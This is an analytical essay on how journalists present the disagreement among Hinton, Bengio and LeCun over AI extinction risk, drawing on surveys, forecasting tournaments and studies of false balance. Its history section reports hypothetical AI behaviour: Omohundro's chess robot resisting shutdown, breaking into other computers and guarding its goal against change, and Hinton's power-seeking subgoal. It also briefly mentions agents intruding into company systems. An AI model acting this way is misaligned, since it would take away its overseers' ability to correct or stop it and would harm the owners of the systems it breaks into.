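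The survey roughly matches either "two of three" or "one against one", depending on how we define alarm. On the fourth question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which is fairly close to two in three. If alarm starts at a 10% chance, the share is between 38% and 51%, which is closer to one in two. The numbers alone therefore give little support to the usual complaint that quoting LeCun against Hinton creates false balance.

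Both formats mislead by reducing a wide range of probabilities to two camps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives second-hand estimates of 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. "Two of three" suggests that most researchers are as worried as Hinton and Bengio, but the median researcher's estimate was a quarter to a half of theirs. "One against one" suggests that half the field thinks the risk is as small as LeCun does, but the median was at least 500 times his figure.

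## Does having built the technology make someone an authority on extinction?

The three laureates' experience building neural networks helps with part of the extinction question. That could be a good reason for reporters to quote them even though they don't represent their field. A survey gives every respondent's guess the same weight, and perhaps the guesses of the people who built the technology deserve more. But much of the extinction argument has nothing to do with building neural networks, and the three drew opposite conclusions from very similar careers.

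### The case for deferring to them

The extinction argument depends partly on what training does to a system, such as whether it ends up with goals its makers didn't intend. People who have trained networks for decades have better-informed opinions about this than senators or reporters. Hinton told the Nobel Prize's interviewer that scientists have "a much better understanding of what this technology is" than politicians or the public, but added that scientists still disagree about whether chatbots understand what they say.

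The three were also right about neural networks when most computer scientists were wrong. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) explains why a layperson should count this kind of success. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something most people don't. In the 1990s only specialists could argue about whether neural networks would ever work, but now anyone with a chatbot can see that they do.

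This was one very large success, though, and Goldman's argument is about repeated ones. Many scientists back unpopular ideas, so a few of them will be right even if none has unusual judgment. Hinton advises young researchers to keep an unpopular idea until they find out why it's wrong, and he admits that most such ideas are wrong. When he was about nine, he heard a radio program on how geologists had dismissed continental drift, and he took courage from it. "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say," he told the interviewer. That helped him with a neglected idea in his own field, but it could hurt him on a question that requires knowledge from other fields.

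Hinton and LeCun were both right to bet on neural networks, so that success gives us no reason to prefer Hinton's view of extinction to LeCun's.

### Warning against one's own interest

Another reason to trust Hinton and Bengio is that they warn against their own life's work. American courts use a similar idea. They normally exclude second-hand statements but can admit one from an absent witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

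Suppose a carmaker's engineer says publicly that the company's brakes are faulty. Perhaps 30 in 100 of its engineers would say so if the brakes were faulty, and one in 100 if they were fine. The statement is 30 times more likely if it is true, so hearing it should multiply our odds that the brakes are faulty by 30. Engineers at a rival company have something to gain from the accusation. If 90 in 100 of them would make it when it's true and 60 in 100 when it's false, hearing it from one of them should multiply our odds by only 1.5.

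The example assumes that the engineer can test the brakes. When someone gives something up to make a statement, that is good evidence that they mean it, but it's evidence about the world only if they are in a position to know whether the statement is true. Hinton's warning shows that he is worried, which few people now doubt.

For a warning to count as evidence because it goes against the speaker's interests, the speaker must also still have something to lose. Hinton did in March 2023, when he was a Google employee and told CBS that extinction was "not inconceivable". By May he had retired, and he had little to lose by warning about AI except the comfort of thinking his work had been harmless. That may be a real loss, but it happened only once, so repeating the warning adds no new evidence. The warnings have since made him far more famous, and by 2026 it would probably be harder for him to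 say he had been mistaken.

Bengio's interests have changed too. LawZero, his nonprofit, has CAN$300 million from governments that would have less reason to pay if the danger were remote. The money might make him slower to change his mind, though it can't explain why he became worried, because he spoke out two years before he founded LawZero. Interests can affect even sincere people. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

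LeCun also spoke against his interest when he criticized language models while Meta was building them. That gives some weight to his opinion of language models, but not to his dismissal of extinction risk, which suited Meta.

### Outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. When medical researchers ran studies and found that the doses didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud.

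Trespassing is easiest on what Ballantyne calls "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will kill everyone is at least as mixed a question. For that to happen in the way Hinton and Bengio fear, developers have to build a superintelligence, it has to seek power that nobody meant to give it, governments and security specialists have to fail to stop it, and its victory has to lead to everyone's death.

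Suppose an expert in deep learning could establish that the first step has an 80% chance of happening, and that the second has an 80% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is then 64%. If the last two steps have a 5% chance each, the probability of extinction is 0.16%. If they have a 90% chance each, it is 52%. Someone who knew everything about neural networks but nothing about security, politics or biology could not choose between these estimates, and most of the disagreement between the laureates falls within that range.

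Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing. The experts might say that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. The second excuse fails here because two people with the same evidence about neural networks disagree.

For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether what people learn in one setting helps them in another. In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at a target under water. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. In a Brazilian study, children who could do the arithmetic to sell corn in the street failed at similar problems on paper. Hinton argues that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, and his only good counterexample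 is a baby controlling its mother. That argument is about evolution and power, and it's unclear how experience with neural networks would help him judge it.

Hinton's defenders could argue that a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without knowing how, so perhaps we don't need a biologist to tell us how a superintelligence would win. This is partly convincing, but chess players start with equal pieces, while a machine would start with whatever access people had given it or failed to protect. How much access it would have is a question about companies, governments and computer security.

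Ballantyne advises trespassers to become less confident, which is different from concluding that the danger is small. The advice applies to LeCun too, though perhaps less strongly. Hinton needs every step to be reasonably likely, while LeCun can put the risk near zero if just one step is nearly impossible. The step he has chosen is close to his own field, since it depends on whether engineers can build machines that don't seek power. But he has to be almost certain about it, and nobody has yet built the kind of machine he has in mind.

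Bengio has done the most to avoid trespassing. Much of his 2023 essay on rogue AI describes what would follow if somebody built a certain kind of machine, and Ballantyne thinks experts can make such conditional claims without leaving their field. Ballantyne also suggests that we "should never trespass alone", and Bengio's international report brings together dozens of specialists. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, tolerate trespassing more than most philosophers do, but they still require the trespasser to judge well whom to defer to. Hinton has occasionally shown this judgment, as when he told the BBC that he was no expert on policy.

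### How a layperson could choose between them

Goldman asks how someone who can't judge a subject could reasonably trust one expert over another. He suggests looking at the experts' arguments, interests and past record, at how many other experts agree with them, and at what their peers think of their competence.

Hinton's peers rate him highly, since he has won the highest prizes a computer scientist can win. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among established experts that someone has mastered the methods and facts of their field. But Hinton's credentials certify mastery of neural networks and, in the case of his Nobel, physics, rather than extinction risk. He suspected a prank when the Nobel committee called because "I don't do physics", and he describes himself as "really a psychologist". His arguments usually reach the public as short, memorable comparisons, but Goldman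 warns that a quick, polished answer may show only that the speaker has had practice.

Bengio agrees with Hinton, but how much evidence his agreement adds depends on how he came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better as evidence than the guru alone, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. A second expert adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who signed a statement because Hinton had signed it would add none. Bengio's agreement does add evidence, because he reached his view without consulting Hinton and gives his own reasons.

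Bengio also does best when the experts are judged by how they argue. According to Goldman, if one expert keeps answering objections and the other doesn't reply, even a listener who can't follow the details has some reason to think the first knows more. Bengio has published long replies to his critics, one by one. This isn't conclusive, because the critics may not have bothered to read them.

LeCun's peers rate him as highly as the other two. Many researchers have shared his doubts about language models, but very few put the risk of extinction as low as he does. He has published a design that he thinks would keep machines safe, which most skeptics have not done. His weak points are his record of predictions and his interests, since he now chairs a company that sells an alternative to language models.

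### Their track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's past success may be a layperson's best guide to whether to trust them. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, which have now passed. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

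The mistake fits Ballantyne's account well. Hinton understood how quickly software would learn to read scans. He knew less about the rest of a radiologist's job, such as advising other doctors and taking responsibility for a diagnosis, or about how slowly hospitals change. His extinction estimate also depends on how institutions behave.

Hinton's revised forecast of when machines will surpass people is almost impossible to score. He gave a 50% chance to the period from about 2028 to 2043, and even after 2043 a single 50% forecast can't turn out wrong, because it is equally compatible with either result. Bengio gave the same period 90% confidence, which makes his forecast easier to test, but we'll have to wait for that result too.

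LeCun has made bolder predictions about language models, and several have failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical argument that language models were "doomed". A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about once in 23,000 tries.

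But models now succeed at long tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 the testing organization METR estimated that Anthropic's model Mythos had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. If such a task needs 50,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would require an error rate of about one in 220,000 tokens. More likely, models correct many of their mistakes, which the formula rules out.

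LeCun now makes an exception for software and mathematics, and he could still be right that language models understand the physical world poorly. But he underestimated the models each time, so when he next says they can't do something, we should probably expect them to do it sooner than he thinks. His errors are much weaker evidence about whether a capable machine would want power.

### Specialists against skilled forecasters

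Forecasting tournaments let us compare larger groups. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, typically over periods of up to two years. They exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the main results in 2023, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

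| Median forecast, or average where stated | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (it did) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average probability given to the progress AI actually made on four tests, including the Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

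The specialists were several times more worried about extinction and less wrong about AI's progress, but the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought extinction was. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which included subjects such as green energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

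The superforecasters' reasoning suggests that their 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI was too low. When the institute asked them to assume that AI would match people at most tasks by 2070, they more than quadrupled it. Faster progress should therefore make them more worried, although quadrupling the estimate only raises it to about 1.5%.

The experts weren't a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who join the tournament and stay to the end may be unusually interested in catastrophe.

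Few participants changed their minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% according to the concerned group and 0.12% according to the skeptical group. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters but included two specialists, so knowledge of the subject didn't determine which side people took.

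Other contests have had mixed results on who predicts AI progress better. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict AI models' scores on two difficult tests, and the models did much better than the forecasters expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI experts underestimated progress even more. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Both accounts can be true if the researchers learned from their first mistake.

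Specialists have kept underestimating AI since then. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a note under that report, the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

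Superforecasters no longer look like the calmer group. In spring 2026, those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at desk work in 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, and the panelists are not necessarily the people who took part in the 2022 tournament. Still, anyone who cites that tournament to show that good forecasters aren't worried about AI should mention the newer figures.

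### When equally qualified experts disagree

Suppose hearing that a Turing Award winner is alarmed should double our odds that the danger is serious. Hearing that an equally distinguished winner is calm should then halve them. With two alarmed and one calm, the odds at most double, and they rise by less if Hinton and Bengio are partly relying on the same experiences. A reader who began at 5% would end at no more than about 10%. The prize can't settle the disagreement, so a news story that gives only each man's title and level of worry leaves out his reasons, which readers need most.

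Readers can judge more of those reasons themselves than the word "expert" implies. Goldman distinguishes the "esoteric" statements in an argument, which only specialists can check, from the "exoteric" ones, which anyone can. When LeCun says that if AI is dangerous "we won't build it", he is predicting how companies will behave, and someone who has followed the car or tobacco industry may judge that as well as he can. On a technical question, such as whether training can give a machine limits it will never get around, a reporter can put Hinton's objection to LeCun, print the answer, and then ask a virologist or security specialist about the steps that none of the three "godfathers" has studied.

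## What do audiences conclude when prominent experts disagree?

Readers who see one expert contradict another tend to conclude that experts in general are divided. Experiments on economics and climate change found this even where nearly all the experts agreed. AI researchers do disagree about extinction risk, so readers who drew that conclusion about them would be roughly right. But nobody seems to have run such an experiment with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The evidence on whether famous names make a warning more convincing comes mostly from small studies of other people.

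### False balance in climate reporting

False balance means giving two positions equal space when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. Critics of the press often use climate change as an example. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for news about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 articles and sampled roughly every sixth one, 636 in all.

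In that sample, 340 articles dealt with whether people were causing the warming. Of these, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural variation explains everything. Another 35.29% mentioned both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was closest to the UN climate panel's conclusions. Only 6.18% mainly cast doubt on the human contribution.

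Boykoff and Boykoff don't accuse reporters of taking the skeptics' side. Reporters were following an ordinary rule of fairness, which is to present both sides of a dispute. The rule also saves work, because a reporter with no time or training to check a scientific claim can quote somebody who denies it. In 1988 and 1989 the papers had mostly followed the scientists. Balanced articles took over in 1990, as a small group of skeptics became influential in the news. The habit didn't last forever, since a later study by Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers were no longer significantly out of line with scientific opinion, according to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*

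The 2004 study also counted 367 articles about what to do, and classed 78.20% as balanced between urgent, mandatory measures and cautious, voluntary ones. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection seems right, because climate scientists can establish that burning fuel warms the planet, but whether a government should impose a tax also depends on costs and values. Giving both answers equal space isn't obviously a distortion.

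### One comment from each side

Counting articles can't show what readers believe after reading them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested readers' perceptions using real answers from a panel of economists at leading American universities. He recruited 402 people online and showed each of them one of four statements, with the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. In half of the conditions, people also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and Koehler told them he had chosen one comment from each side.

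| Statement, in brief | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panelists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

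Koehler asked how much the economists agreed, how likely two of them chosen at random were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The second question has a correct answer, the sum of the squares of the three percentages, which is shown in the last column. Participants had all the numbers they needed, and the two comments added no information to those numbers.

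The comments still changed the answers about the carbon tax and taxi fares. People who had read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than people who had seen only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two divisive statements. The overall effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement once the experiment's other factors were set aside, and it was not statistically significant on the question about 20 further economists. Perhaps people read the numbers correctly but felt less sure that they amounted to a consensus.

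Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments where people estimated films' overall scores from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews. Reading an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst made people distinguish less clearly between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics. The effect was largest when people had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to pay attention. Newspaper readers probably pay more attention to a quotation from a famous scientist than to a sentence about a survey, so the effect could be stronger outside the laboratory.

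Koehler didn't test why the numbers failed to cancel out the effect, but he suggests several causes. One is that people are bad at allowing for how somebody chose an example. In an older study, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even though they knew he was unusually cruel. Two opposing comments may also make readers think in terms of two camps, which pulls their estimates toward an even split. Or seeing experts disagree may leave readers feeling that nobody knows the answer.

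### Remedies

Many editors prefer to quote both sides and add where most experts stand. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR both recommend a similar approach. *The Influence of Weight-of-Evidence Strategies* (2016) found that telling readers how experts are divided removed some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. Koehler's participants had the most precise version of that information, but the comments still affected them.

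In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that reading a contrarian's view made people think there was less agreement among scientists, even when they also read a statement of the mainstream view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. A statement emphasizing the consensus reduced the weight people gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*. If the finding about expertise carries over to AI, a Turing Award may affect readers' impressions less than the presence of someone who disagrees.

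Reporters can also invite more people from the larger side. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this with mock television debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. Three experiments with 887 participants compared panels of three supporters and three deniers with panels of five supporters and one denier. They found no evidence that outnumbering the denier protected viewers' opinion of the vaccine, even when all the guests spoke. A short explanation of false balance before the debate did protect it, at least among university students. Readers may therefore learn less from the phrase "two of the three godfathers" than it seems, since audiences don't reliably respond to a head count.

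These effects don't always appear. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* reports experiments from just before and after the 2020 American election, in which falsely balanced reports mostly had no effect on beliefs about voter fraud. Most Americans probably already had firm opinions on that subject. Fewer have firm opinions about AI, and a survey of 2,519 American adults found that the issue isn't polarized (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). Balanced reports might therefore have more influence on beliefs about AI.

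### Two opposite complaints

People who take extinction seriously may complain that quoting LeCun makes a fringe view look equal to the worries of most researchers, while people who think the fear is absurd may object to quoting Hinton for the same reason. Both complaints rely on an analogy with climate coverage, where reporters could look up what the evidence showed and how many scientists accepted it. There is no comparable body of evidence for AI extinction, because it has never happened and would involve machines that don't exist yet. Reporters can only go by how expert opinion is divided, and each complaint makes a claim about that division that needs checking.

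The 2023 survey of AI researchers undercuts the complaint that Hinton is fringe. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 10% is the bottom of his range. He could be fringe only if the researchers who didn't respond were far less worried than those who did. Whether the complaint about LeCun holds depends on what counts as his view. About half the respondents share it if it means a risk below 5%, but far fewer do if it means a risk of practically zero, though some did answer 0%.

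If we call researchers alarmed when they put the risk at 10% or more, two random respondents would be on the same side only 50% to 53% of the time, and the minimum possible with two sides is 50%. This split is more like Koehler's divisive statements, on which the pair of comments did little harm, than like the carbon tax. Field also found that the experts in his survey fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, which gives the two-sided format some support.

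The third film experiment points to a different problem. Koehler asked people how much the critics had agreed with one another. The average rating was 3.63 among those who saw only the review counts, 2.53 among those who also read the best and worst reviews, and 4.48 among those who read two typical ones. Quoting Hinton and LeCun is more like showing the best and worst reviews than showing two typical ones. A reader who sees only them could correctly guess that the field is split but miss the many researchers in between. Quoting two researchers who both say 5% would mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding how widely opinions vary.

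False balance can still occur on smaller questions within the debate for which there is evidence. Since July 2026, it is no longer a matter of opinion whether AI agents can find unknown flaws in software and break into another company's computers, and a story that quoted one expert on each side would mislead. Whether a state should pass a bill like SB 1047 is closer to the climate policy questions that Inkstain wanted to separate from the science. Giving supporters and opponents of such a bill equal space seems fair, even if a majority of AI researchers favored one side.

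Watching two sides argue doesn't necessarily move people to the middle either. The Munk Debate hardly changed its audience's vote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event in March 2026 that included a two-sided conversation about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees chose to come, so their answers are weak evidence about newspaper readers, but they show that newcomers can leave a two-sided discussion more worried.

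### Whom people trust

Recent polls find that Americans would rather hear about AI from independent scientists than from companies. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) ranked independent scientists first and reported that people don't trust chief executives. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, university researchers and international bodies were the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, but one in five people trusted nobody. That share was 30% among people very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so those most likely to share Hinton's fears may be harder than average for any expert to reach.

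The preference for independent experts is modest. In Fathom's *Insights Report* (2025), 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI and 50% trusted technology companies. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which people trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they worried that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. This is compatible with the other polls, since people can trust AI scientists less than other scientists and still prefer them to executives.

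Bengio best matches the kind of expert people say they trust, as a university professor who chairs an international report. Hinton presumably gained trust by leaving Google, and LeCun presumably lost some through his years at Meta. But these polls ask about kinds of people, not about the three by name, and people who say they trust university researchers may not change their minds because of one.

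### Does the messenger matter?

A direct test would give people the same warning and vary only the name attached to it, such as Hinton, Bengio or an unknown professor. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest is an April 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks. It showed each of seven news items to 50 Americans. One was a Fox News article about the "godfather" of AI, based on Hinton's "not inconceivable" remark to CBS.

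The researchers asked people to list likely causes of human extinction before and after they saw the coverage. About 30% of those who read the Hinton article gave AI more prominence afterwards, compared with 48% for a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and 52% for an *Economist* item that didn't rely on a comparable celebrity. Readers of the Hinton article raised their estimate of the risk by about four percentage points on average, compared with 11 points for an essay by Yudkowsky in *TIME*.

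Hinton's name may still influence audiences, because the items also differed in length, wording and format, and participants trusted Fox News much less than the other outlets. Hinton's remark was also far more cautious than Yudkowsky's essay, which demanded that the world shut down AI development. With 50 people per item, the gap between 30% and 48% is about nine people. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that a famous creator's warning works in any setting.

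The same group has repeatedly asked Americans to name three likely causes of extinction, without mentioning AI in the question. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later and 24% in the latest round. Otto calls the method rough, and chatbots became part of daily life over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the rise the godfathers caused.

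Appeals to expert opinion did worse still in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll of the American public. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something similar, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. The argument that experts are worried raised estimates the least, less even than a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. Readers of the poll pointed out a simple explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and the median participant had started at 11%. Accurate news about what researchers think would therefore reassure many people, while Hinton's 10% to 20% would not. One commenter on the poll proposed trying Hinton, Bengio and Musk by name, with LeCun for contrast.

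In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their estimate and seven raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The numbers are tiny, but they are some evidence that a reply from someone like LeCun could cancel or even reverse the effect of a warning.

In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested how audiences respond to a speaker who has changed his mind. They showed each of 727 Americans one of three videos from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who campaigned against genetically modified crops and later defended them. In one video Lynas only argued for the crops, in another he also said what he used to believe, and in the third he explained why he had changed his mind.

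Viewers of either conversion video rated Lynas's arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the plain version did, and higher ratings were associated with slightly more favorable attitudes to the crops. Lyons and colleagues found no evidence that the conversion worked by making Lynas seem more honest or expert. The contrast between the videos was weaker than they intended, because about half the people who saw the plain version also thought he had changed his mind.

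If Hinton's change of heart affects audiences as Lynas's did, it would make his reasons seem stronger without adding to them. That's uncertain, because Lynas moved toward the scientific consensus and brought reassuring news, while Hinton brought alarming news to a field without one.

The most recent evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the first script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, while conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like conjecture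 in July now seemed plausible to them. The groups were small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. Still, a reporter who wants readers to take the subject seriously might do better to describe what the agents did than to quote another famous person's fears.

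## What became of those who had warned of extinction for decades?

The extinction argument that Hinton and Bengio now make is more than seventy years old, and other people had worked out nearly all of it before either man took it up. These earlier thinkers included some of the great scientists of the twentieth century, a philosopher who pays a company to freeze his body when he dies, and a writer who never went to high school. Reporters often present the idea as Hinton's, but some of its earlier advocates have had more attention since 2023 than ever before.

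### From Turing to Russell

In 1951 Alan Turing argued that computers would probably surpass their inventors' intellect eventually, so "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He didn't say whether this would be good or bad, as Khatchadourian (2015) notes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to today's argument in a 1960 article for *Science*. He warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we need to be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. He also saw why cleverer machines wouldn't solve the problem: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, anticipated LeCun's side of the argument. He agreed that people would have to keep a computer's goals "attuned with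 our own", but was not convinced this would be difficult.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, explained how machines might quickly become far more intelligent than people. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

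Good is an awkward person to cite as an early source of the warning, though. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had only ever seen people cite that one paragraph. Good's paper opens by stating that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, apparently because he thought we might otherwise destroy ourselves. He later changed his mind and, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

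Eliezer Yudkowsky also began as an enthusiast. In *Is it possible for Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) to destroy the human-race?*, Simkin quotes a forecast that Yudkowsky made in 1996, when he was a teenager. In the forecast, computers double in speed every two years until machines as intelligent as people take over the work of improving them. The first doubling after that takes two years, but the machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. No real machine can be infinitely fast, so something has to interrupt the process, but the arithmetic doesn't show when.

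Yudkowsky wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to do it. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless its makers first solved some very hard problems, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working on those problems instead. He changed his mind about twenty years before Hinton did.

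The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) why even a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous. In his example, a chess-playing robot would have reasons to resist being switched off and to break into other people's computers. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would no longer try to win at chess. Omohundro expected such "drives" in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

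Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combines this argument with a second claim, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The second claim, which Melanie Mitchell doubts, is essential because without it we could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it shouldn't kill people. Khatchadourian didn't think Bostrom was trying to be deeply original, and saw his contribution as bringing the rigor of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic life.

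In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested building machines that are unsure what people want as a possible remedy. Suppose a household robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first gives her the chance to switch it off, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will stop it only if the plan is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. This works only while the owner judges well and the robot remains unsure, since a robot certain of its plan would gain nothing by letting her decide.

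### Whom do Hinton and Bengio credit?

Hinton's "very general subgoal" of getting more control is the same idea that Omohundro illustrated with his chess robot. Omohundro imagined an ideal decision maker that always picks the action with the best expected result, while Hinton talks about the agents that companies are building, which have to set subgoals to finish long tasks. Hinton's version is therefore easier to connect with real systems, but Omohundro's is more complete because it includes the machine's reason to protect its goal. If Omohundro is right about that, engineers can't count on correcting a badly chosen goal later.

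Hinton has said that others saw the danger twenty years before he did, and he credits Turing by name. Bengio credits Russell, whose book he read in draft. There is little public record of either man crediting Omohundro or Bostrom, though they could easily have done so somewhere in their hundreds of interviews.

### What Hinton thought in 2015

Hinton had discussed the danger with Bostrom in 2015, eight years before he left Google. Both men spoke that year at a conference on AI at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton gave the keynote. Bostrom complained there that some people thought controlling AI was probably hopeless and others thought the problem would solve itself, which gave both groups an excuse to do nothing.

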